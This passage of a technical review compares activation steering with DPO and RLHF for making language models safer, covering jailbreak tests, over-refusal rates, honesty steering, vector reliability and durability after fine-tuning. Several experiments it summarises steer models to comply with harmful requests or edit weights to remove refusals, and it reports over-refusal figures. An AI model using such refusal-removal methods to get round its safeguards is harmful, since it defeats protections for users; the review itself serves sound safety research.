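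For CAA, Guan and colleagues used the activation at the last token of each response. Probe-based steering fitted a linear classifier to tell the safe and unsafe activations apart, then added the direction that the classifier used. Flow-based steering trained a small network f to predict how an activation from an unsafe response would have to move to resemble one from a safe response. While the model runs, the method applies this prediction in three steps:

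$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{T}{3}\,f(h,t) \qquad \text{(three times, with } T = 0.7\text{)}$$

T sets the strength, and t gives the network its position along the path. Unlike a fixed vector, the flow correction depends on the current activation. It also requires many more weights than a vector. On Llama, the flow network has roughly 50 million, compared with about 42 million in the LoRA that DPO trained. Flow-based steering leaves the original weights unchanged, but it is closer to training an extra component than to adding a vector.

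For the test, the researchers put harmful requests from a standard benchmark inside two families of adversarial prompts. One family uses role-play, and the other discourages the model from refusing. A language model judged whether each answer gave usable help with the request. Its verdicts matched those of a human reviewer on 98.6% of 624 answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declined. These are the averages over the three models:

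| Method | Harmful compliance, role-play | Harmful compliance, other attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.411 | 0.288 | 0.205 | 0.659 | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.277 | 0.653 | 0.790 | 0.713 |
| CAA | 0.407 | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.790 | 0.753 |
| Probe-based | 0.409 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| Flow-based | 0.308 | 0.198 | 0.281 | 0.616 | 0.782 | 0.793 |

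DPO prevented 93% of the base model's harmful answers to the role-play prompts, and flow-based steering prevented 25%. Both methods declined about the same number of harmless requests, so DPO's advantage did not come from refusing all requests more often.

The averages hide large differences between models. Most of the added over-refusal came from the smallest Qwen model, which already declined 48% of harmless requests. DPO raised this to 69% and flow-based steering to 63%. On the two larger models, DPO's over-refusal stayed within two percentage points of the base model's. The whole fall in the flow method's average MMLU score also came from the smallest model, whose score dropped from 0.576 to 0.432. The HumanEval differences mean little. Each model's score is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests a test of 50 problems, so DPO's deficit is about five answers out of 150.

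### Whether the simple vectors had a fair test

CAA and probe-based steering hardly changed the models' behaviour, possibly because the vectors were too weak. Guan and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1 and added them at strength 1, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli had needed vectors whose length was a substantial fraction of the average activation's. A later sweep tested strengths up to 4 on a mixture of attacks. At one layer of the smallest model, CAA reduced harmful compliance from 0.606 to 0.514 and also reduced over-refusal. An even stronger vector might have done better at that layer.

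On Llama, raising the CAA strength from zero to 4 at layer 16 increased harmful compliance from 0.388 to 0.618 and reduced over-refusal from 0.115 to 0.020. The vector seems to have discouraged refusals of every kind. A safe response in the data can be either a refusal or a helpful answer with harmless content, so the contrast between safe and unsafe responses may have captured something other than declining to help.

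Guan and colleagues chose the steering layers by testing four candidates on 64 prompts from the same benchmark they used for the final test, which may have slightly inflated steering's scores. But they did not tune the steering strengths in the main comparison, and they left out vectors trained on preferences, such as those of Cao and colleagues. Bounhar and colleagues criticise a method that averages sparse activations for not optimising its direction on preferences, arguing that this makes it less effective. In several AxBench settings, preference-trained vectors outscored LoRA trained on the same pairs. CAA's poor results here are therefore good evidence against averaging at low strength, but little evidence of how well the best vector obtainable from 5,406 pairs would perform.

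### More data and cleaner data

Guan and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the smallest model. They compared the 5,406 filtered pairs, which all contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, with the full set of 63,094 preference pairs, whose responses need not differ in this way. The table shows harmful compliance under the attack that discourages refusals. The base model scored 0.349.

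| Pairs | DPO, full set | DPO, filtered | Flow, full set | Flow, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.318 |
| 200 | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.274 |
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.337 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.240 | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| 2,000 | 0.263 | 0.128 | 0.301 | 0.269 |
| 5,000 (full) or 5,406 (filtered) | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.353 | 0.256 |
| 63,094 | 0.099 | none | 0.353 | none |

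DPO gave a better result with the filtered pairs than with the full set, which was nearly twelve times as large. On Llama too, harmful compliance under this attack was 0.000 with the filtered pairs and 0.125 with the full set. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DPO in general, where a smaller mixture chosen for the quality of its preferences outperformed larger individual datasets.

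CAA stayed between 0.340 and 0.353 at every size, with either kind of data. Adding pairs reduces the random error in an average, but it does not remove a confound that the pairs share, such as answer length.

With 100 or 200 filtered pairs, flow-based steering outperformed DPO, and Guan and colleagues conclude that it may be a practical choice when safety data are scarce. The training schedule weakens this conclusion. DPO went through the data twice in batches of 256, so it made only about two updates to the weights with 100 pairs, and a little over 40 with all 5,406. Flow-based steering went through the same 100 pairs ten times in batches of at most eight, which gives more than 100 updates. DPO scored almost the same as the base model at 100 pairs because it had barely begun to train. La Cava and Tagarelli's DPO models had also changed very little after training on 100 pairs. Neither study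 shows how well DPO works with so few pairs when it is trained in smaller batches until performance on held-out prompts stops improving.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

A developer cannot collect examples of every dangerous request, so it matters whether training on one kind of harm helps with another. Guan and colleagues trained each method separately on general safety, cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity (insults, discrimination and psychological abuse), then tested it on all four. They ran each combination three times.

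DPO transferred best to other kinds of harm on average. On Llama, DPO trained only on toxicity reduced harmful compliance with cybercrime requests from 0.612 to 0.358. Flow-based steering reduced it only to 0.602 when trained on the same pairs, but to 0.483 when trained on general safety. CAA and probe-based steering stayed close to the base model in almost all cases, including on the kind of harm their examples covered.

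The pattern was different on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the two methods tied when trained and tested on general safety. Harmful compliance was 0.323 with DPO and 0.299 with flow-based steering, against 0.387 for the base model. The gap of 0.024 between the methods is smaller than the 0.045 by which repeated flow runs typically varied. These runs used 1,500 pairs, which gave DPO only about 24 updates. With the full 5,406 pairs, the same model had scored 0.048 with DPO and 0.195 with flow-based steering on a similar test. DPO's clear lead on the largest model therefore depended on having several thousand pairs, or on the longer training that came with them.

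Cybercrime is hard to compare with the other categories because it had only 787 training pairs. On Llama, DPO trained on general safety did better on cybercrime requests (0.249) than DPO trained on cybercrime (0.423). The cybercrime run had half as much data and half as many updates, which may explain this result as well as anything about the subject.

### After harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after making it safe, for instance to improve how it follows instructions, and this can weaken its safeguards even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. They did not repeat DPO afterwards, and they applied the old steering interventions to the new weights without recomputing them. Harmful compliance with the role-play prompts changed as follows:

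| Method | Before | After | Rise | Below the base model before | Below the base model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.411 | 0.735 | 0.324 | | |
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.436 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.299 |
| Flow-based | 0.308 | 0.602 | 0.294 | 0.103 | 0.133 |

CAA and probe-based steering again tracked the base model, at 0.739 and 0.735.

DPO's compliance rate rose more than flow-based steering's but still ended lower, because it had started much lower. Flow-based steering's rate rose by 0.294, and a rise of 0.128 would have been enough to reach DPO's final rate. Most of DPO's rise is not specific to DPO. The base model's rate, with no added safeguard, rose by 0.324, since the fine-tuning also weakened its developer's safety training. DPO's rate rose by 0.085 more than that, so DPO did lose some of its protection. The result is also poor in absolute terms, because the DPO models complied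 slightly more often after the harmless fine-tuning than the base models had before it.

The flow method's apparent durability comes mostly from one model. On Llama, its harmful compliance fell from 0.153 to 0.099 after fine-tuning. On the larger Qwen model, it rose from 0.118 to 0.927 and DPO's rose from 0.067 to 0.869, so neither safeguard was very effective there. Under the other attack, harmful compliance rose more on average with the flow method (0.159) than with DPO (0.132).

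Even the Llama result depended on the layer. A flow network trained for layer 8 instead of layer 16 gave better protection at first, with harmful compliance of 0.077, but this rose to 0.712 after fine-tuning. A developer who picked the layer with the best initial score would have picked the less durable one. Guan and colleagues combined the two approaches, using a probe that reads activations to trigger refusals, and recovered most of DPO's lost protection.

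### Steering and DPO on personal values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared the methods on giving advice, where the best answer depends on the person asking and is less clear than when refusing dangerous requests. They used a psychological theory that describes people by how they rank 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. They took 152 real profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and used language models to help write scenarios in which two values conflict. In one scenario, someone must choose between a funded six-month residency and staying to help elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins.

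For each scenario, the system picks the two relevant values that matter most to the user. It then applies either a steering vector for each value, a LoRA trained with DPO for each value, or a prompt naming the values to favour and those to give less weight. The researchers used about 137 contrasting pairs per value for both steering and DPO, but the texts differed. DPO on the short original answers made the model's advice too brief, so they had GPT-4o expand the answers for DPO and kept the short versions for steering.

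A language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values. The value match is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A second model scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, value match | Llama, logic | Qwen3 8B, value match | Qwen3, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
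| Base model | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| DPO and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

On Llama, DPO was modestly better than steering on both measures, with or without the prompt, but the gap was much smaller than in the safety experiment. One reason may be that advice can lean towards achievement or tradition in roughly the same way on every prompt, while a safe model has to respond differently to similar requests.

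On Qwen3, steering alone matched users' values better than DPO alone, but it reduced the logic score by 0.84, compared with 0.09 for DPO. Because DPO changed the model less in both respects, the difference may reflect how strongly each method was applied more than which gives the better match for a given loss in logic. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also searched less thoroughly for good steering settings on Qwen3 than on Llama. Adding steering to the prompt was clearly not worthwhile on Qwen3, since it barely changed the match and reduced the logic score by 0.74.

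The logic scores deserve some caution. Human raters gave a sample of answers from DPO combined with prompting 3.88, while the automatic judge gave the combination 3.41. The raters did not score any steered answers, so the judge may have been too harsh on those as well. But the paper's example suggests that some of the loss in logic under steering is real. For the residency scenario, the steered model recommended going, as the user's values implied, but its warning that the opportunity might "propel you into a new orbit" had no clear connection to the problem. The DPO model also recommended going, but acknowledged the user's other commitments.

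### Honesty steering without a trained baseline

Some of the most impressive recent steering results come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They collected honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B in 50 scenarios, by changing an instruction in its system prompt. A linear classifier then gave them a direction v̂ for honesty and a boundary m between the two groups. Their best-scoring method, steer-to-target-projection, checks each token's position along that direction, ρ = h·v̂, and intervenes only if it is on the dishonest side:

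$$h \leftarrow h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m, \qquad h \text{ unchanged otherwise}$$

The target s lies on the honest side of the boundary. If the boundary is at 6 and the target at 10, a token at 3 moves to 10 and a token at 7 stays at 7.

On MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to say things they know to be false, this raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Herbster and colleagues also used the same vector to make two players in a social deduction game more honest, and the win rate of the players those two were trying to deceive rose from 49% to 95%. In a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data, the vector raised the MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%. The vector came from the original model, so this direction evidently still affected honesty after that particular fine-tuning.

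Given these results, CAA's failure in the safety experiment seems less likely to apply to simple vectors in general. The honesty direction was nearly the same as the one CAA would have produced from these activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. Much of the difference in results probably comes from the data and settings. Herbster and colleagues averaged activations over whole responses instead of taking the last token, tried all 80 layers, and measured strength in units of the gap between honest and dishonest answers. A plain fixed vector worked best at four times that gap. Applying it to both the prompt and the response raised an automatic honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, while applying it to the response alone raised the score to only 38.

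Herbster and colleagues compare steering with the unsteered model and with honest and dishonest system prompts, but their main results do not include a model trained to be honest. They point out that their method cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, against 15% for steering in a 2025 study by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. But Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked better than steering, so the new vectors would have to beat that fine-tuning result. The 50 scenarios already contain honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, so one could run DPO on them directly. *Representation Tuning* (2024) compared steering and fine-tuning for honesty on Llama-2-13B, using contrasting answers to factual questions.

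Steer-to-target-projection, the method with the highest MASK score, also reduced general ability on Llama. The activations for many ordinary questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method moved them unnecessarily. A gentler version that moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary preserved ability better and scored 75.5%. A comparison with DPO would need to report both honesty and general ability, since either method can improve one by reducing the other.

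### DPO as a stand-in for online reinforcement learning

Researchers usually choose DPO for these comparisons because it is easier to run than RLHF. It is also a respectable baseline. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which DPO had a win rate of about 61%, as judged by GPT-4, and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, had about 57%. But an overall win rate is weak evidence of how the two would compare on rare harmful answers.

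For safety, DPO's reliance on a fixed set of responses matters more. Guan and colleagues trained three different models on the same responses, so the DPO data didn't include what each model would itself write in response to an adversarial prompt. Online reinforcement learning can include such prompts and score whatever the model produces. If DPO has reduced harmful answers to 2.7% on every such prompt, and online training then samples 16 answers per prompt, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the 16 is harmful, and the next update can make that answer less likely. DPO on the original pairs cannot find these remaining failures because it doesn't sample new answers from the model.

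This suggests that online training would control harmful compliance at least as well as DPO, but it might not be better overall. DPO had already left little to improve on these test prompts. A reward model that scores every refusal highly could teach the model to decline harmless requests, and continued sampling would reinforce that mistake. Training details also matter a great deal. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) trained models against a lie detector and found that using data from outside the current policy was one of the conditions for making them more honest. It reports deception rates from 95% down to 25% with an online algorithm and a detector of middling accuracy, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. Replacing DPO with a single online run would therefore test only that run's settings, and quite different settings could reverse the ranking.

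So neither DPO's win over CAA nor steering's occasional wins over DPO show how steering compares with RLHF. The safety experiment does show that, with several thousand clean pairs and models of up to 14 billion parameters, DPO controlled behaviour much better than the three steering methods as Guan and colleagues ran them. The main experiment used one training seed, but the average gap of 0.281 between DPO and flow-based steering is several times the variation between repeated runs in the transfer experiment. A single seed is a bigger problem for small differences, such as the 0.004 between the two methods' over-refusal rates.

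Guan and colleagues' study has two other, more serious limits. It used fixed adversarial prompts, so it did not measure how well either safeguard resists an attacker who keeps changing the prompt until one works. Its models were also far smaller than the strongest current ones, and the results may not carry over to those, since a moderate upgrade changed the ranking of methods in the Gemini trial.

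### A decisive comparison

A test that could settle the matter would start from a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference or reward training, in at least three sizes. All methods would use the same pool of human preference labels, in amounts from 100 to 100,000 pairs. The best candidates for steering are CAA with a proper search over strengths and layers, a vector trained on the preference pairs, and one vector per layer trained on a reward. The test would compare these with DPO and with full online RLHF, using a reward model trained on the same labels. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) already compares offline preference learning, its online variants and online RLHF on shared datasets, so the remaining step is to add steering to such an experiment. It should also include a well-written prompt, since prompting has done well elsewhere.

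The researchers would need to give each method the same amount of tuning and train it until held-out performance stopped improving. With a fixed number of passes through the data, small datasets would again leave DPO almost untrained. The researchers would measure computation separately, because a reward-trained vector may match RLHF in behaviour without taking much less computation to find.

Experiments would also have to compare the methods at strengths that reduce the model's usefulness by the same amount. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) makes this possible by treating the number of DPO training steps as a strength setting and filtering DPO's outputs with the same fluency and coherence checks it uses for other methods. One could plot harmful compliance against over-refusal for every strength of every method, and do the same for general ability. The better method would have a lower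 rate of harmful answers at every level of over-refusal, rather than only at the setting its developers chose.

The final test would use new prompts and attackers who can adapt to each safeguard, with several training runs per method. It would need many prompts because the best methods may all have low failure rates. Reliably distinguishing 2% from 4% harmful compliance takes about 1,100 independent prompts per method, roughly three and a half times as many as Guan and colleagues used for each attack. If a vector trained on the same labels matched online RLHF across these tests, steering could replace the weight updates. If plain CAA matched it, developers could also do without the reward model and the sampling.

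## Reliability, side effects and durability

If steering were all that kept a model aligned, it would have to work on nearly every input, because no trained safeguard would catch the cases it missed. But for many behaviours, vectors averaged from contrasting examples shift the model in the wrong direction on a large share of inputs, and they often change behaviours that the developer wanted to leave alone. Feedback training also has side effects, and later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of either method.

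### Variation between inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first paper to study how much a vector's effect varies between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues computed CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes, and tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

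The slopes varied widely within every set. For corrigibility, most clustered around a high value. In other sets, such as one about preferring short-term rewards, the questions split into two clusters, and sometimes the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on one of them. In several sets, almost half of the slopes were negative, which is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

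A negative slope does not always change the answer. If the target answer starts 4 logits ahead and steering cuts that lead by 1, its probability only falls from 98% to 95%. If it starts half a logit ahead, the same cut makes the other answer the more likely one.

The answer format explained some of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B in their examples, as CAA requires, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when B was the target answer, and a vector for self-awareness when it was A. Balanced examples stop a vector from simply favouring one letter, but they don't make the model equally easy to steer towards both.

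The researchers also added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on plain prompts usually worked on these too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They tended to carry over less well the more the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour. That correlation was weak, but it is a concern for alignment because developers most need steering when a model is behaving unusually.

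Tan and colleagues did not run the same test on a fine-tuned model. Training can also backfire. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. But in the safety comparison by Guan and colleagues, DPO reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts to 2.7%, so it failed on few of them.

### What predicts a working vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering using 36 question sets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts from which CAA computes its vector, with 250 examples for each vector and 500 test questions. All seven helped on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering still moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

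Repeated samples of 200 or more examples gave almost identical vectors, so the failures were not due to which examples happened to be chosen, and adding more would not have helped. The failures had more to do with how the activations were arranged, and two measurements on the training examples predicted how well a vector would work.

One is how closely the difference for each pair of examples agrees with the average difference. Suppose a toy model has activations of two numbers, and two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so a steering vector made from that average describes neither pair well.

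The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of examples. Braun and colleagues scaled positions along the vector so that the positive examples averaged 1 and the negative ones −1. If positions within each group follow a normal distribution, about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of zero when the standard deviation is 0.5, and 31% when it is 2. For behaviours with closer agreement and cleaner separation, steering had larger effects and shifted the model the wrong way on fewer questions.

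A developer can compute both numbers before steering. They seem more useful for rejecting a vector than for approving one, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that a larger activation gap does not mean better steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that a single direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. Tan and colleagues suggest that the examples may be poor, or that what people call one behaviour may be several inside the model, in which case a developer could try splitting the data. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to extend to preference-trained vectors like those of Cao and colleagues, but are unsure about methods whose edit depends on the current activation. They tested only one model, from 2023, and only on multiple-choice questions.

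### How strongly to steer

Turning up the strength of a good vector increases its effect but also harms the model's other abilities. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a bound on each. They score an aligned response as 1 and a misaligned one as −1, and write B for the model's average score. Helpfulness, P, is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. With B₀ and P₀ for the unsteered model and α for the steering strength, the bounds are

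$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\big(a\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big), \qquad P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}b^2\alpha^2\big)}$$

The constant a reflects how well the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers, and b reflects how much it disturbs unrelated ones. The constant c, which is at most 1, sets how close the second bound is to the true value without steering. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, so for weak steering the gain in alignment grows in proportion to α, while the loss of helpfulness grows with α².

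The theory rests on three assumptions:

- The change that steering causes in the final activation grows in proportion to α.
- On questions about the target behaviour, this change raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least a fixed margin for each unit of strength.
- On unrelated questions, it acts like random noise on the logits of the likeliest tokens.

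Wolf and colleagues checked the theorem's assumptions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. The change was roughly proportional to steering strength when the strength was small, and the noise was close to normally distributed. For the margin, they measured the gap between the average aligned and average misaligned answers, but the theorem requires a stronger condition.

The results of Tan and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption about the margin. On an input where the vector pushes the wrong way, the margin is negative and stronger steering makes the model worse. Wolf and colleagues' claim that strong enough steering can guarantee an aligned response to any attack therefore holds only for inputs on which the vector points the right way.

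Their fitted values were between 0.5 and 3 for a and between 0.33 and 0.66 for b. To see what range of strengths this favours, take a = 1 and b = 0.5, set c to 1, and treat the bounds as estimates. For a model that starts with 25% aligned responses and 80% correct answers, they give:

| Steering strength | Aligned responses | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
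| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 31% |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raises alignment by 46 points and lowers accuracy by 2. Going from 2 to 4 raises alignment by only 5 points and lowers accuracy by 16. If a point of alignment matters as much as a point of accuracy, the best strength is about 2.2. Wolf and colleagues found a similar value in practice. A strength of 2.5 was enough to switch the average score from negative to positive, or the reverse, for every behaviour they tried, with a moderate loss on MMLU. In two of their four tests, they steered a chat model towards more harmful or more racist behaviour because it was already well behaved.

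A developer who relies on steering alone cannot stop at a strength of 2.2, though, because one response in 30 would still be misaligned. In this example, cutting that to one in 1,000 lowers accuracy by 23 points. Bringing out rare behaviours also reduces accuracy sharply. If only one response in 1,000 were aligned at the start, raising that to about half would take a strength of 3.5, which would reduce accuracy to 61%.

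Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering, though they did not test this. They reason that fine-tuning takes many small steps that can account for several behaviours at once, while steering takes one large step in a single direction.

### Changes in other behaviours

Treating the damage as random noise can understate it, because steering can also shift other behaviours systematically. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured these shifts in *SteeringSafety*, using 17 datasets covering seven areas, including harmfulness, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning. They steered three models of two to eight billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less bias. They compared five methods, including CAA, for each target.

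Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square change across the n datasets outside the target area:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here y_d is the model's score on dataset d. If two of 12 scores move by 20 points and the others don't change, E is 8.2 points. Large changes carry more weight than small ones, and an unplanned improvement raises E as much as an unplanned harm of the same size.

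Steering hardly harmed reasoning, with an average entanglement below 2%. It had much larger effects on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation. In these areas, the highest averages were above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% on the other two models, and the worst single decline in social behaviour was 76%. A developer who checks a steered model only on tests like MMLU would miss most of these changes.

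The direction of the side effects was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering models to comply with harmful requests made them more sycophantic, but one steering method also made Llama and Qwen less likely to covertly change a user's stance when rewording their opinion.

Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. For hallucination, this ratio was above 1 in only two of 15 combinations of method and model, and steering made hallucination worse in four combinations, all on Gemma. The ratios were highest for harmfulness, between 4.5 and 9.4 for the two best methods, but there the goal was to remove a safeguard by making the model comply with harmful requests.

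In these runs the researchers filtered out vectors that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the activations on a prompt match a stored pattern. For harmfulness, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold for a match. On Llama, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination left the model partly jailbroken and more openly biased.

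### Methods that do less damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the steered activation so as to disturb other features as little as possible. They scale the original activation h to length 1 and look for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen similarity to the target direction. Among all the candidates, their method, COAST, picks the one that minimises

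$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{ref}}\,h_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\big]$$

where h_ref stands for activations on ordinary text. The matrix Σ makes it expensive to move in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

As a simplified example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and ignore the requirement on length. Ordinary activations lie mostly along the diagonal (1, 1), and steering has to add 1 to the first number. Adding (1, 0) moves the activation 0.71 along the diagonal. Adding (1, −0.8) also adds 1 to the first number but moves the activation only 0.14 along the diagonal, so it interferes less with what the model normally represents there.

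On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, more collateral damage by this measure correlated with lower accuracy on six benchmarks, with coefficients stronger than −0.9. On Gemma-2-9B, plain vector addition made the model comply with harmful requests on 30–40% of attempts, but performance dropped by 10–20%. At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition and added 0.9% to 4% overhead when running the model. These figures are best cases.

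Σ also measures how much ordinary text uses a direction, not how much the direction matters. In the example, the vector with the lower penalty moves the activation further along the other diagonal, which ordinary text rarely uses. If a seldom-needed safeguard lay there, the method would assign only a small penalty to damaging it. Nguyen and colleagues let developers give chosen features more weight, but developers would first have to know which features to protect.

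Herbster and colleagues reduce damage by leaving most tokens alone. Besides the method that moves dishonest tokens to a fixed target, they tested one that reflects them across the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

ρ is the token's position along the honesty direction v̂. With the boundary at 6 and α = 1, a token at 3 moves to 9, and a token at 5.5 moves to 6.5. A fixed vector would move both tokens the same distance.

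The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B while its system prompt told it to deceive users or to dismiss their feelings, and a language model scored the answers out of 100. With steering at the best layers, the model scored about 62 to 77 for honesty and 71 to 78 for compassion, while coherence stayed between 87 and 95. The researchers had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model, so the coherence scores partly reflect that choice.

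The advantage of selective steering was clearer in longer conversations. The steered model talked to an unsteered copy of itself for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. The fixed vector caused a lot of repetition, both within answers and across turns. The selective methods caused much less and still kept the model honest or compassionate. An honesty score of 77 is still too low for a safeguard used alone, although a system prompt ordering the model to deceive is a severe test.

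### The side effects of feedback training

RLHF can cause some of the same problems. Siu and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which RLHF made models more sycophantic and less truthful, and amplified their political biases. Sycophancy can arise from an error in the reward when labellers slightly prefer answers that agree with them.

SteeringSafety does not measure the side effects of RLHF. All three of its models had already been trained on feedback, so any sycophancy from that training is part of the baseline. To compare the two methods on the same terms, researchers would need to run the same 17 datasets on a model before RLHF, after RLHF, and with steering in place of RLHF.

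Guan and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between flow-based steering and DPO. Applying the entanglement formula to their averages for over-refusal, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval gives side effects of 4.9 points for flow-based steering and 4.0 for DPO. DPO reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by 38 points, or almost 10 points for each point of side effects, compared with about 2 for flow-based steering. However, none of the four tests covers social behaviour, where steering did the most harm in SteeringSafety.

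In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report a small measurement of a side effect of full RLHF. They trained five unsteered models with PPO on conversations about being helpful and harmless. When users asked for a brief summary, the trained models' answers were 11% shorter on average, although the training was not meant to make them briefer. The change ranged from 3% longer to 23% shorter, so the side effects of RLHF also vary between models. This side effect is harmless, and it is little evidence of how RLHF affects sycophancy or honesty.

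### After further fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues ran that training as a control for an experiment on durability. Developers can build steering into a model's weights before they release it, but users often fine-tune the model afterwards. The edit changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

The unit vector d is the direction for the behaviour, and dd^⊤W is the part of the matrix's output along that direction. Setting a to 1 removes that part, smaller values weaken it, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it. Unlike adding a vector, this edit only rescales what the model already computes, so it cannot introduce a behaviour that is absent.

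The researchers removed refusals of harmful requests from five models of three to 14 billion parameters, and separately made the models' answers briefer. Removing refusals is the opposite of alignment, but refusals are easy to count. They then fine-tuned the steered models either on general instruction data, in which about one example in 1,000 was a refusal, or with RLHF, using a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The averages were:

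| | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, then supervised fine-tuning | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of steering's effect on refusals, and RLHF undid 2%. The results varied by model. After supervised fine-tuning, SOLAR-10.7B refused as often as it had before steering, while Llama-3-8B kept a little over half of the effect. The effect on brevity survived better on average, probably because the training data contained little that worked against brevity.

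Glass and colleagues warn against concluding that RLHF is gentler, because the two kinds of training used different data and settings. Part of the gap may arise because RLHF can reinforce only refusals the model produces itself, while supervised fine-tuning gives it refusals to imitate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the steered model refuses 6% of those, it produces a refusal for RLHF to reinforce about once in 17,000 responses.

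Training reversed less than 0.8% of the edit to the weights in every run, even when refusal had returned completely. It evidently restored refusal through another mechanism, which the experiment did not identify. Someone inspecting the weights would find the edit almost intact and could wrongly conclude that it still worked. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering again along the same direction would no longer help, but they did not test this.

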